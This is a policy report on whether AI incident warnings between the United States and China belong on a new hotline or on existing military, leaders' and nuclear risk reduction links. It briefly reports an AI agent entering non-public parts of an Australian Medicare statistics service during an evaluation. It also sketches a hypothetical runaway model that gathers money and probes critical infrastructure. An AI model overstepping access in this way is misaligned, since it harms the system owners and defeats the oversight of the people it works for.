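# A separate AI hotline, or AI on existing military, nuclear and cyber crisis links?

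## What choice do governments face when they set up a channel for AI incidents?

A hotline is a permanent voice or text link between two governments or their armed forces for urgent messages. The best-known is the direct line that the United States and the Soviet Union set up in 1963, after the Cuban missile crisis showed that ordinary diplomatic messages travelled too slowly for a nuclear crisis. States have since added telephone lines between defence ministries, offices that exchange notices of missile launches, and lists of people to call about computer attacks. Governments that worry about dangerous AI incidents now have to decide whether these links are enough or whether AI needs its own channel.

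In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, along with a dialogue on the technology. They have not said publicly who will run the channel, which events it will cover, or what a government should do when it receives a message. The channel may be a new system, or it may be an agreement to send a new kind of message over an existing line.

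### What Washington and Beijing agreed in September

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in 2023 that experts should discuss AI risk, and American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024. The two governments then held no official AI dialogue for more than two years, which Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, called remarkable given the pace of the technology. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi agreed to start a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

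The incident channel took shape in the talks before Xi's return visit to Washington. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent focused on it when he met Chinese officials the weekend before the summit. The American side proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Beijing took longer to confirm anything. When a *New York Times* reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry on 24 September whether China had agreed to an emergency line, as Bessent had said, the spokesman, Guo Jiakun, pointed to an earlier statement on the trade talks and suggested asking the responsible department, which he did not name (Yicai, *中美是否同意建立关于AI安全的紧急联络热线*, 2026).

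Confirmation came at the end of the visit. The White House published its *Fact Sheet* (2026) late on Friday, 25 September, and the Chinese government published its own text the next day. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the relevant passage from each, and the two differ only slightly.

| | White House text | Chinese government text |
|---|---|---|
| Name for the technology | "Super Intelligence (SI)" | "AI" |
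| Status of the dialogue | the two countries "established" it | the two sides agree on its "establishment" |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| The channel | for "SI incidents", still to be established | for "AI incidents", still to be established |

The White House announced that both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence," Trump's preferred name for AI, but Beijing kept "AI" in its own text. The renaming is probably cosmetic, and if so, the two versions cover the same events. In most writing on the subject, however, superintelligence means a system far more capable than people at nearly everything, and by that definition a drone that loses its way would not be an "SI incident." Someone still has to write a threshold for this channel, and the two governments are starting with different terms.

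Only the dialogue has a date. Neither government committed to having the incident channel working by any particular day. This matters more than whether the dialogue is to happen "by November" (a deadline) or "in November" (a month).

Washington and Beijing also disagree about what larger project, if any, the arrangement belongs to. Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, wrote after the summit that "international dialogue cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as quoted by Stan. Asked whether a dialogue between two countries was a sufficient framework, Guo said China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, according to Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). The two countries can warn each other of an accident without settling this disagreement, but it would start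 to matter if other countries asked to join.

China and the United States also agreed to sign a memorandum of understanding on crisis communications between their militaries, according to the Chinese foreign ministry's summary, reported in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two governments are therefore planning an AI channel while strengthening military communications, but they have not publicly explained how these plans fit together.

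### What November added

Bessent gave the fullest American description of the channel on 10 November, in remarks prepared for the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He said the two sides had agreed on a direct channel for alerting each other to serious incidents. The dialogue as a whole, he said, should "prevent a misunderstanding between our two systems", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a Reuters story. He also expected the two sides to compare methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgment in command. China's public summary did not list those subjects.

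The speech describes a narrower channel than the September texts do. As the small outlet EconoTimes paraphrases it in *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), each government would swiftly notify the other of a serious incident involving "its" models. Taken literally, that covers an American model that goes wrong under American control, but not a warning about a laboratory in a third country, and it's hard to apply to a model that anyone can download and run. Bessent may not have meant the word so strictly, but governments would staff and trust a channel for reporting their own accidents differently from one for reporting anyone's.

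Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, alongside the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation summit. Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), reported that Xi said the two countries should communicate and coordinate more closely on the security risks of AI and keep the technology under human control, and that the two sides agreed to draw up an action plan for their overall relationship. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) added that Trump had talked about superintelligence with Xi without defining it. The most specific result came from Bessent, who told CNBC the next day that the presidents had agreed that no major military operation should start without human involvement, according to *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent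 says* (2026), a Reuters report carried by AsiaOne.

That is a pledge about how each military will use AI. It may prevent some incidents, but it doesn't set up a contact line for when one happens. Neither Xinhua's account of Shenzhen nor the Reuters story about Bessent's interview mentions the incident channel. It is also unclear whether the exchange promised for November took place. The original announcement, Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), scheduled the next round of the dialogue for that month. EconoTimes reported on 17 November that the governments had still not announced a separate date, and the two accounts of the summit don't mention such a session. Officials may have held it as part of the Shenzhen meetings. The presidents are next scheduled to meet at the G20 summit in Miami in December, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026).

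That leaves three gaps in the public record, and they are large ones:

- Staffing. No one has announced which office on either side will send and receive messages, or whether people will sit by the line at night.
- Threshold. Neither government has published a definition of a reportable incident. Huxiu's *中美AI具体谈了什么？* (2026), a Chinese commentary, makes the sharper point that the two sides have not settled who decides whether something is a serious national security threat.
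- Required response. A government that receives an alert has no published duty to reply, investigate, share data or hold back its own forces.

Officials may have agreed on some of this privately. In an article for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, summarised by EconoTimes, Christopher LaRoche argued that the two countries still have no shared criteria for notifying each other and no common idea of how to respond. LaRoche warns that one side could mistake a technical fault for an attack.

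### What counts as an AI incident

In this report, an AI incident is a discrete event in which an AI system malfunctions or behaves unexpectedly, or in which someone compromises or misuses it, and which needs an urgent response. Because the event must be discrete and the response urgent, the definition excludes the slower concerns that occupy most diplomacy about AI, such as job losses, chip exports and the general race for better models. The incidents it covers still vary widely, as three examples show.

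Ruhl (2024), in *The U.S. and China Need an AI Incidents Hotline*, imagined an American autonomous system in the South China Sea that malfunctions or loses contact with the rest of its swarm. The US military would want to tell the Chinese military that nobody ordered what the system is doing. This short message would have to arrive within minutes, and the person who most needs it would be an officer deciding whether to shoot.

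A government that learned a dangerous model's weights had been stolen might want to warn others. Weights are the numbers a model acquires in training, and anyone who copies them can run the model and strip out its safeguards. In a memo in the spring of 2026, Kratsios accused Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI from American companies, according to Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026). The memo does not document a particular theft of weights, but such suspicions might make an American official hesitate to alert Beijing about a stolen model. Both governments would gain from a quick exchange if the thief were a criminal group, but if one suspected the other, the alert would read as an accusation.

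The third example has already happened, though not between rivals. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's models, working as an agent (a system that carries out tasks on computers by itself), entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. OpenAI said the model was in an internal training and evaluation exercise and reported no evidence that it had reached individual patients' records, according to EconoTimes. If the computers had belonged to a Chinese ministry, its technicians would have seen an intrusion from an American company, with no obvious way to tell a runaway test from espionage. A useful warning would have needed times, network addresses and a log of the agent's actions, all held by employees of a private firm.

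The choice of channel is hard mainly because the three cases need different senders, readers and speeds. A line between defence ministries suits the swarm case but would probably work badly for cases like the Medicare one.

A fourth story shows that a government may have little reason to use any channel when it catches a mistake in time. Huxiu retells a CNN report of 18 September about an American intelligence analyst who, during the war with Iran, used an AI chatbot to process information on a Chinese cargo ship. The chatbot produced a false report that the ship was carrying nuclear weapons parts to Iran. Aircraft were already in the air for a boarding operation when a senior analyst reread the report and stopped the operation. CNN relied on four sources, the Pentagon declined to comment, and the Chinese foreign ministry said it did not know of the matter. If the story is right, this was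 an AI incident by the definition above, and a serious one. Yet once the operation was off, Washington had little reason to tell Beijing about it. States send warnings when silence looks riskier than embarrassment, so a channel would have mattered here only if the mistake had been discovered after soldiers had boarded the ship. Huxiu's commentator also notes that the CNN story appeared two days before Bessent's talks and suggests a connection. Neither government has drawn one, and the timing alone is weak evidence.

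### Four things that people call a hotline

The word "hotline" covers at least four arrangements that serve different purposes. Reporters' comparison of the new US–China channel to the Cold War "red telephone" is therefore slightly misleading.

A leaders' line connects heads of government, or people who can fetch them quickly. Leaders use it to make decisions and reassure each other. A president can say that an event was an accident, hear the reply, and promise something in return. The model is the 1963 link between Washington and Moscow, and Washington and Beijing have had one since 1998. Defence ministries have similar lines, such as the US–China Defense Telephone Link, which dates from 2008. Messages on these lines carry authority, but the lines are poorly suited to sending technical logs, and officials will hesitate to wake a president over something they do not yet understand.

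In a formatted notification system, the two sides agree in advance what information each message will contain: what happened or is about to happen, where, when, and what equipment is involved. Trained staff can send a notice at any hour without first asking a minister how to phrase it. The notice is meant to inform the other side, above all so that it doesn't misread an event its own sensors will detect, such as a missile test. No one needs to negotiate over the system, and because the notices are routine, sending one doesn't signal alarm.

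Cyber diplomacy relies heavily on a simpler tool, the directory of contacts. Each state names an office or official whom others can reach about a certain kind of incident, and keeps the entry up to date. A directory costs little and can include a hundred countries as easily as two, but it doesn't guarantee that anyone will answer or have permission to speak.

Finally, regular consultation means scheduled meetings. Godek and Elmgren propose such meetings for AI in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, borrowing from the US–China talks on military safety at sea. Such meetings let officials agree on terms, review past incidents and get to know the people they may have to believe later, but they are useless in the first hour of a crisis.

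Of these four, Bessent's "direct channel" for alerts sounds most like a notification system, and the new AI Dialogue is plainly a regular consultation. In its own text, the White House does not promise a line on which Trump and Xi could bargain in an emergency. People who expect a leaders' hotline may be getting something closer to an alert system, which could well be more useful.

### Three options

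In 2024, before either government had committed itself, Ruhl named two ways to set up an AI hotline: a dedicated channel or "an explicit agreement to discuss AI incidents on existing hotlines". Governments could also combine the two.

A separate AI channel would have its own contacts, procedures and message formats. Its staff would know what a model is and what an agent can do, and could tell at once that an incoming message was about AI. But governments would have to run another office and decide in every emergency whether to use it.

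The second option uses links that states already have, and the important word in Ruhl's phrase is "explicit". Existing links can already carry a message about a rogue AI agent, but without a prior agreement, the duty officer who receives it has no instructions for it, may not know whom to tell, and may wonder whether it is a trick. Ruhl's precedent is the Accidents Measures Agreement of 1971. Washington and Moscow, which had had their hotline for eight years, agreed on the importance of using it for nuclear accidents rather than building a second one, and also agreed to give warning of planned missile launches. Ruhl suggested a similar text for AI, which could also oblige each side to announce major training runs or new AI-enabled military systems. Those announcements would require much more of both governments than an accident line does, since they touch on closely guarded secrets.

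In a combined system, governments would discuss military incidents over military lines and use a new contact for cases that fit nowhere else, such as a commercial model that breaks into foreign computers. The September package could grow into such a system, with an AI channel alongside a stronger military link. But a combined system needs rules for which channel a message takes and who inside each government sees it. Without those rules, two lines can be worse than one, because each office may assume the other has already called.

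### Six tests for comparing them

It is hard to prove that any hotline works, because governments classify most crisis communications and nobody can rerun a crisis without the hotline, as Ruhl concedes. This report therefore has to compare links by what they can do in theory, what is known of their record, and how well they meet six tests.

Speed comes to mind first, and people often measure it wrongly. The right measure runs from the moment anyone notices the incident to the moment a person who can act on the warning understands it. In 1962 sending the message was itself slow, because Soviet diplomats in Washington handed their telegrams to a courier and hoped that he would go straight to the Western Union office. Today a message crosses the Pacific instantly, and hours are more likely to pass while a company decides to tell its government, officials agree on a text, and somebody translates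 it.

A message can serve as a warning only if each end has an expert who understands what the AI system did and can ask the right follow-up question, whether the subject is a drone's control software or an agent's access to a server. Experts are also limited in what they may tell each other. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, quoted by EconoTimes, thought that cooperation might begin with narrow exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive, but warned that distrust could hold back even those.

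Governments also need to agree on what triggers a message, what it must contain, and what the receiver does next. This is LaRoche's point about shared criteria, and it applies to existing links as much as to a new one. Without an agreed procedure, the officials at each end would have to improvise, even with working equipment.

A channel should also survive political quarrels, because that is when governments need it. China has let calls go unanswered in past crises. The present arrangement has already had a mild test, when the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced AI chips for China three days before the Shenzhen meeting. The presidents met anyway, which is a somewhat encouraging sign for the dialogue but very little evidence of whether anyone would answer an incident line during a military confrontation.

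A channel needs money for secure equipment, translators and round-the-clock staff, though the sums are probably minor for two large states. Trained people are scarcer, and so is the attention of senior officials, who have to practise with a channel before they will trust it. All of these demands are harder for small countries to meet, which makes shared or existing links more attractive to them.

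The last test is whether a sender knows which office will receive the message, whether that office can speak for its government, and how far up the message will go. The US Treasury, an unusual home for a security hotline, has led the talks on the American side. Huxiu could not identify a Chinese office that had clearly taken on the channel.

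## Could military and leaders' hotlines carry warnings about AI?

The United States and China already have two emergency telephone links, one between their presidents and one between their defence ministries. Nothing technical stops an official from using either to warn of an AI incident, but the other side might not answer in time. In five of six well-known cases since 1999, the Chinese side refused an American message, ignored it or kept the caller waiting.

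### How each link works

The 1963 link between Washington and Moscow was a teletype circuit, not the red telephone of legend. An operator typed a message in the sender's own language, and a machine at the other end printed it. Staff there translated it and took it to their leader, who answered the same way. Neither side had to agree to a conversation or schedule one. Freeman and McFarland (2026) note in *Seatbelts for Speeders* that text gave each side time to read carefully before responding. Engineers later moved the link to satellites and added fax and email, but it remained a written link.

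Washington and Moscow used their hotline dozens of times, according to Freeman and McFarland, including during the Six-Day War of 1967. The closest Cold War parallel to a stray AI weapon came in December 1984, when a Soviet missile flew off course and crashed in Finland. Moscow reportedly used the hotline to tell Washington that the launch was a mistake, but this account has very little documentation.

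The Beijing–Washington leaders' line works quite differently. Bill Clinton and Jiang Zemin agreed on it in October 1997, and their foreign ministers announced it the following April as a secure telephone link between presidents. China Brief's *Understanding the PRC’s Selective Use of Military Hotlines*, an analysis from 2024, sets out the steps of a call:

1. One side notifies the other that it wants to talk.
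2. The other side decides whether it agrees to a discussion.
3. Officials on both sides schedule the call.
4. The two principals speak.

Chinese officials need approval at each stage, and the procedure includes a 48-hour window for responding.

The Defense Telephone Link (DTL) connects the two defence ministries in much the same way. American officials proposed it in the early 2000s, and the two sides agreed to it in February 2008. In 2015 they added video calls and named the link as a channel for the notices of major military activities that they had promised each other in a 2014 understanding.

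It is unclear how long a call on the DTL takes to arrange. Karson and Koh's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* says that the line requires 48 hours' advance notice, while China Brief describes 48 hours as a window for the response. Neither quotes the rule. If 48 hours is a minimum, the two militaries would have to change the rule before they could use the line for a runaway drone. If it is a maximum, a willing Chinese officer could agree to a call within ten minutes. Under both accounts, the caller must request an appointment before the two sides can talk.

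The Military Maritime Consultative Agreement (MMCA), which the two countries signed in January 1998, is a series of meetings, though it often appears in lists of US–China crisis channels. In 2026 its working group met in Hawaii in May, and again in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November together with the annual session. According to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026), officers reviewed how well each side had followed the agreed rules for encounters at sea and in the air, discussed safety measures and picked topics for 2027. A naval officer who has just lost control of a drone can't call the MMCA, but the two navies could use its meetings to agree beforehand on what such an officer should do.

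### Which calls got through

The table draws mainly on Freeman and McFarland's account. It adds China's 2016 seizure of an American underwater drone, which discussions of AI hotlines tend to leave out.

| Event | Who tried to reach whom | What happened | How solid the evidence is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1999: US aircraft bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade by accident | President Clinton to Jiang Zemin | Jiang refused the call for several days, and China suspended military contacts | Good on the refusal |
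| 2001: a US spy plane and a Chinese fighter collide near Hainan | US ambassador Joseph Prueher to the Chinese foreign ministry | The ministry answered after 12 hours | Good on the delay, but accounts differ on which line the Americans used |
| 2016: a Chinese ship seizes a US underwater drone | US side to the Chinese ship, by radio | The ship acknowledged the messages and then ignored them | Fair; the DTL seems to have played no part |
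| 2020: China fears an American attack before the US election | General Mark Milley, chairman of the Joint Chiefs, to his Chinese counterpart | The call went through | Fair on the call, weaker on the exact words |
| 2022: Nancy Pelosi, Speaker of the House, visits Taiwan | Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin and Milley to their counterparts | Neither could reach them | Good on the outcome, thin on the details |
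| 2023: the US shoots down a Chinese balloon | Austin to Defence Minister Wei Fenghe, over the DTL | Wei refused | Strong: the Chinese defence ministry gave its reason |

The 2001 case is weaker evidence about hotlines than people usually assume. Karson and Koh write that calls on the leaders' line went unanswered in both 1999 and 2001. But the 12-hour wait that Freeman and McFarland describe followed an ambassador's call to a foreign ministry, which is an ordinary diplomatic channel, not a hotline. American officials may have tried the leaders' line as well. The wait is still some evidence of how quickly Beijing was prepared to talk.

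A hotline can be in working order but go unused for political reasons. Karson and Koh point out that China never formally suspended the DTL, either in 2022 or during the balloon dispute. According to ChinaTalk, Beijing did suspend a series of military and law enforcement dialogues, along with talks on climate change, over Pelosi's visit.

Milley's 2020 call to China is the one clear success. Retired officers and other unofficial contacts had told the Pentagon about China's fears, so Milley knew what to say. Ruhl reports that he allegedly said, "If we're going to attack, I'm going to call you ahead of time." He was reassuring people who already believed that something terrible might be about to happen.

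In 1999, by contrast, Jiang would not take President Clinton's call for days, even though the bombing was an accident. Washington would be making roughly the same call after an American AI system had done damage in China. Two cases can't establish a rule, but they suggest that a warning has a better chance before anyone is hurt than an explanation has afterwards.

The 2016 episode is the closest of the six to an AI incident at sea because it involved a drone with no crew. The Chinese ship acknowledged hearing the Americans but kept the drone for the time being. A better communication link would not have helped, because there was no misunderstanding to clear up.

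The public record probably makes the lines look worse than they are, because a refused call is more likely to reach the newspapers than one that quietly calmed people down. Americans also made the approach in all six cases, so we can't tell from them whether Beijing would warn Washington about a Chinese model.

### Why Beijing lets the phone ring

Several Chinese scholars describe China's silence on hotlines as a policy. Wang Xue of Nanjing University, quoted in China Brief, wrote in 2024 that China refuses and delays calls "to demonstrate resolve and exert pressure to prevent accidental escalation". The reasoning seems to be that American commanders will take fewer risks near China if they can't count on a phone call to defuse an incident.

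Hu Bo, who directs a centre for maritime strategy at Peking University, argued in 2021 that great powers in a crisis always want to prevent incidents, but also to limit the adversary without giving up much themselves and to keep their own forces free to act. Freeman and McFarland report that Hu also thinks the Cold War comparison is misleading, because the United States and the Soviet Union were roughly equal in military strength, while China is the weaker party and can't safely be as open. Wu Riqiang of Tsinghua University similarly argues that in nuclear policy, Beijing puts its ability to retaliate, and secrecy, ahead of reassuring the other side.

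Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment says that Chinese leaders fear a good hotline would "embolden perceived American military provocations", especially surveillance close to China's coast. Freeman and McFarland take their title from this fear that a crisis line would be like a seat belt for someone who means to speed.

Hu Yumin and Ma Yingjie of the People's Liberation Army (PLA) National Defense University doubt that such measures can do much, because they leave the "deeper or more fundamental contradictions" untouched. China Brief uses the remark to explain China's view of hotlines. But it comes from a 2017 article comparing the US–China nuclear relationship with trust between Washington and Moscow, so Hu and Ma may not have had the DTL in mind.

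Other reasons relate to how the Chinese state works. Freeman and McFarland describe a system in which orders flow down much more easily than information flows up. A junior official who talked to a foreign government without instructions could face charges of foreign influence, so nobody talks until the top leadership has settled on a response, which may take days. An American defence secretary who got through on the DTL would also have reached a minister whose role was mainly diplomatic. China Brief noted in 2024 that the minister, Dong Jun, did not sit on the Central Military Commission, which commands the armed forces, and had no real power to decide anything.

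China is sceptical of hotlines but does use some. Indian and Chinese units have at least six along their disputed border, and battalion and brigade commanders can use them immediately, without the 48-hour procedure. China Brief calls these the only Chinese hotlines that work for immediate crisis management. China also agreed to a naval hotline with Vietnam when relations were good, though it has left calls from the Philippines unanswered during a period of bad relations. Hu Bo himself wants a line between the American and Chinese theatre commands, the regional headquarters that direct operations.

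China Brief concludes that an unanswered call means Chinese leaders see no immediate danger of escalation, and that they will answer when they do. Freeman and McFarland read the contrast between 2020 and 2023 in a similar way. If that is right, warnings about AI could go unanswered. Chinese leaders were already frightened before Milley called in 2020, but when a model has escaped or someone has stolen it, the people who need to be worried may know nothing until they read the warning.

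### The state of the military channels in 2025 and 2026

Relations between the two militaries have improved a good deal since November 2024, when Dong refused to meet Austin. Robertson (2024), in *China defense minister declines US meeting, breaking military talks*, described the refusal as the first breakdown in a year. In November 2025 Dong met Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, in Kuala Lumpur. According to AP's *US and China agree to set up direct military communication channels*, Hegseth said afterwards that the two countries would set up military-to-military channels and that relations had "never been better". Freeman and McFarland called the announcement a ritual that American defence officials had performed many times with little practical effect.

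The meetings have at least continued. The MMCA groups met in Hawaii later that month, as Daily Tribune's *China, U.S. meet as tensions simmer* (2025) reported. In July 2026 Alvaro Smith, the Pentagon official responsible for China, said that communication between the two militaries was "stronger than it has been in years", according to Stars and Stripes (2026). Smith was speaking at the Chinese embassy's party for the PLA's anniversary, so he may have overstated the improvement out of politeness.

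The commander of China's Eastern Theater Command, which faces Taiwan, then held a first bilateral meeting with the American commander for the Pacific at a conference in Canada. A Chinese commentary, *中美两军恢复战区级沟通意味着什么 建立机制降低风险* (2026), described the meeting as a step towards managing friction where it is most likely. These two officers' forces would probably be the first to encounter a stray drone. But a meeting is not a hotline, and two years earlier China Brief had found no record of one at that level.

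The most concrete item is a planned memorandum on crisis communication, which the US and Chinese militaries agreed in September to sign "as soon as possible", in Xinhua's words. Their working group on crisis communication, which dates from 2020, held its fourth meeting in Washington on 2 and 3 November. The senior officials were Cynthia Carras for the Pentagon and Senior Colonel Wang Wei for the PLA. The two sides discussed additional channels and faster ways to communicate, according to Newsroom America's *U.S., China Hold Annual Crisis Communications Talks in Washington* (2026). The Chinese summary, in Xinhua's *Chinese military confirms maintaining coordination on dialogues with U.S* (2026), refers to avoiding misunderstanding and miscalculation, but neither summary mentions AI.

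In mid-November, *США и Китай готовят меморандум для предотвращения военных инцидентов* (Церковный, 2026) relayed a *South China Morning Post* report that talks on the US-China memorandum on preventing military incidents were going slowly because of disagreements inside the US administration. The two sides hoped to finish before the Shenzhen summit. The day after the summit, Global Times listed recent contacts between the two militaries, and the list did not include a signing of the memorandum.

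Military officers are talking more, and at a more useful level, than they were in 2024. But the meetings all took place while political relations were good, and none of them shows that anyone would answer the DTL on the day of a collision.

### The case for keeping military AI on military lines

Suppose an American drone with faulty software is flying towards a Chinese destroyer. The destroyer's captain has to decide whether to shoot it down, and the captain's superiors have to decide what the drone's approach means. A military officer, unlike a technology regulator, can order nearby units to hold their fire. The American military also knows where the drone is, whether it is armed and whether other drones of the same type are in the air.

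The first message in such a case would require little knowledge of machine learning. Washington would give the drone's position, course and speed, say that nobody ordered the approach, and perhaps add that it would not treat the drone's destruction as an attack. Officers on both sides already know these terms and can check the message against their radar. Experts could explain the software fault the next morning.

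Trump and Xi's pledge to keep humans involved in military AI decisions, which Reuters reported in Defense News, strengthens the case somewhat. If a weapon acts without an order, the other side will want to know whether that was an accident or a broken promise. Only the armed force that owns the weapon can answer, and its answer would have to be convincing.

Godek and Elmgren reach a similar conclusion. They would adapt existing defence channels, including the MMCA, the DTL and the regular Defense Policy Coordination Talks, to deal with military AI "in the physical world". That covers drones, ships and aircraft, but appears to leave out AI agents that break into computer networks, even military ones. The limit is sensible because the existing rules and meetings concern encounters between vessels and aircraft. For instance, officers at an MMCA meeting could agree on a radio signal that means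 "this craft is no longer under our control".

The present lines fit this case less well than the argument implies. The DTL reaches the defence ministry, which would have to pass the warning to the command that controls the destroyer. For the first few minutes, ordinary radio between ships may be better, as long as the crews have agreed on the words. Ministers would use the DTL later that day to stop the incident from growing. For the military case, the best addition would be something like Hu Bo's theatre line, but as immediate as the telephones on the Indian border.

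### A stolen model is a poor subject for a general

Ruhl wanted an AI hotline to cover civilian systems as well. In Ruhl's example, China learns that a very capable model trained by a leading laboratory in a third country has begun to behave strangely. The model is accumulating money on the world's stock markets and trying to get into systems connected to critical infrastructure. Beijing and Washington may have only minutes to act together.

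The people who could do something about this run stock exchanges, power grids and data centres, and neither defence ministry commands them. An officer who received the warning over the DTL would have to find the right civilian agency, explain a subject the officer may not understand, and relay the agency's questions back. A warning about a criminal group that had stolen a model's weights would raise the same problem. Karson and Koh name the lack of specialist knowledge as a weakness of both existing lines, since someone has to judge how serious the event is as well as describe it. They would put AI notifications in civilian agencies, partly because military contacts are especially likely to suffer when political relations worsen.

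Using a military line can also turn a civilian fault into a military matter by changing what the message seems to mean. If the Pentagon calls the PLA about an American company's model getting into a Chinese power company's computers, a Chinese officer will reasonably ask how the Pentagon knows. Even if the company told the government, which then used the wrong line, the officer may find it easier to believe that the American military was involved from the start.

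The leaders' line avoids part of this problem, because a president can instruct both regulators and generals. It would suit an incident so large that both governments had to act at once. For anything smaller, using it would be too much to expect of officials who don't yet know what has happened.

China's fear that a hotline would encourage American patrols applies directly to military AI, because a line for accidents might make the Pentagon more willing to send autonomous craft close to China. The fear hardly applies to a stolen AI model, which involves no patrols. Beijing therefore has the least reason to refuse warnings about incidents like theft, but a military line is also least suitable for carrying them.

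### Could an AI annex repair the existing lines?

Supporters of the existing lines can reasonably reply that the two governments could write Ruhl's explicit agreement as an AI annex to the rules of an existing line. The memorandum on crisis communication would be an obvious place for it, since no signing has been announced.

Such an annex could waive the 48-hour notice period for AI incidents, if that period is a formal rule. The telephones on the Indian border show that the Chinese military can work without it. An annex could also require each side to keep a technical expert on call and to agree on a standard form for the first message. It might name a civilian agency that the duty officer must contact, but the military line would then start to become a relay for a civilian channel, which would add delay.

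Switching from voice to text would probably help more than any of this. Ruhl has proposed a written link on which the receiver can acknowledge a message without formally replying, and Freeman and McFarland think this might suit the Chinese system. A fairly junior officer could confirm that the warning had arrived without starting a conversation or committing the leadership to anything. The sender would not need an appointment, and a warning about a runaway drone can serve most of its purpose as soon as someone reads it. The DTL would then be more like the Washington–Moscow link of 1963 than the telephone line that the United States and China built in 2008.

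The annex could not make a government willing to use the line. The closest thing to a trial was the 2015 changes, which gave the DTL new equipment and a wider official purpose. American officials believed the link was meant for events like the balloon, but when Austin tried to use it in 2023, the Chinese defence ministry replied that the United States had "not created the proper atmosphere" for a conversation.

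## Could nuclear risk reduction centers carry warnings about AI?

A nuclear risk reduction center (NRRC) is a government office that exchanges security notices with its counterparts abroad, day and night. The link between the American and Russian centers works even when relations are bad. The centers check it every two hours, and were still doing so in 2023, the second year of full-scale war in Ukraine. If an American AI system caused an accident in Russia, they could probably carry a short warning about it. The United States and China have announced no link of this kind. They could copy the centers, but that would take much more work than using an existing line.

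### What the two governments agreed in 1987

The centers were originally meant to do more. Senators Sam Nunn and John Warner proposed "crisis control centers" for Washington and Moscow in 1982, according to the U.S. State Department's *United States Nuclear Risk Reduction Center (NRRC)* (2012). *Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers* (Gottemoeller and Zhukov, 2023) recounts that their working group wanted the staff to watch for events that might lead to a nuclear incident, keep in touch during an act of nuclear terrorism and discuss each side's nuclear doctrine. An incident the following year strengthened their case. In September 1983, a Soviet early-warning system falsely reported five American missiles, and a colonel, Stanislav Petrov, decided not to escalate the alert.

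The agreement that the two governments signed on 15 September 1987 was much smaller. Gottemoeller and Zhukov cite CIA reports from the negotiations that the Soviet delegation was responsible for keeping the centers strictly to nuclear matters. Under the U.S. State Department's text of the *Agreement on the Establishment of Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers*, each side runs a center in its own capital, staffs it as it sees fit and meets the other side at least once a year to discuss how the system works. The agreement has no end date, and either party can leave on 12 months' notice. In its commentary, the department describes the centers as a supplement to the leaders' hotline, with no role in managing crises.

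The United States put its center in the State Department, and The White House (1988) named the assistant secretary for politico-military affairs, H. Allen Holmes, as its first director. The Soviet Union put its center in the Ministry of Defence. A notice from Washington therefore goes from diplomats to soldiers, which is useful if the soldiers are the ones who might otherwise be alarmed.

Gottemoeller and Zhukov argue that the narrow mandate helped the centers last, because governments could add one agreement at a time. Gottemoeller is a former under secretary of state for arms control, so she isn't a neutral judge, but the American center did grow. It began with one partner and two kinds of notice, and by 2023 it served 13 treaties and agreements and exchanged messages with more than 50 partners.

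### How a notice travels

According to the U.S. State Department's *NRRC Watch Center*, an outgoing American notice goes through these steps:

1. A government agency drafts the notice in the format that the treaty partners have agreed for that kind of event.
2. A watch officer proofreads the draft and checks it against the treaty, and other staff review it.
3. The center sends it in English, inside a time window that the treaty or the drafting agency sets.
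4. The receiving center translates it.

When a notice arrives from Moscow, the American watch officers translate it and send it to the agencies concerned. If it is urgent, they telephone military and intelligence agencies over secure lines before the written version is ready. The officers work in three eight-hour shifts, and one who is qualified in Russian must always be on duty.

Most of the time saved comes from the format. Each kind of notice has standard wording in a fixed order, so the drafter doesn't have to compose anything and a computer can translate some of the notices. Gottemoeller and Zhukov describe the notices as "in essence preauthorized", meaning that nobody senior has to approve the act of communicating.

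The 1987 agreement does not oblige the receiver to answer a notice, but it does provide an "orderwire", a side channel with a printed record on which the operators at each end type to each other to coordinate a transmission. They can presumably use it to confirm that a message has arrived without committing their governments to a view of it. This is close to the silent acknowledgement Ruhl wanted for a link with China.

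The centers originally communicated by fax at 4,800 bits per second, with encryption keys on floppy disks. They moved to encrypted email in late 1995, according to the specialist blog post *Obama used a cybersecurity link for the first time to warn Russia* (2016). Hammer (2023) reported in TIME, in *Inside the Little-Known U.S. Arms Control Center in Daily Contact With Russia*, that the lines to Russia now run over both satellites and undersea cables and that the American center has two back-up sites.

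The American center opened on 22 March 1988 and began formal operations on 1 April. By the end of that year it had exchanged 1,800 treaty messages with Moscow. In 2022 it handled about 5,000 messages with all its partners. That was the last full year before Russia suspended New START, the treaty limiting long-range nuclear weapons. The center's director, Jody Daniel, gave the figures to Gottemoeller and Zhukov.

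| Agreement | Subject of the notices | Received in 2022 | Sent in 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New START | US and Russian long-range nuclear weapons | 891 | 1,182 |
| Vienna Document | military forces and activities in Europe | 1,561 | 36 |
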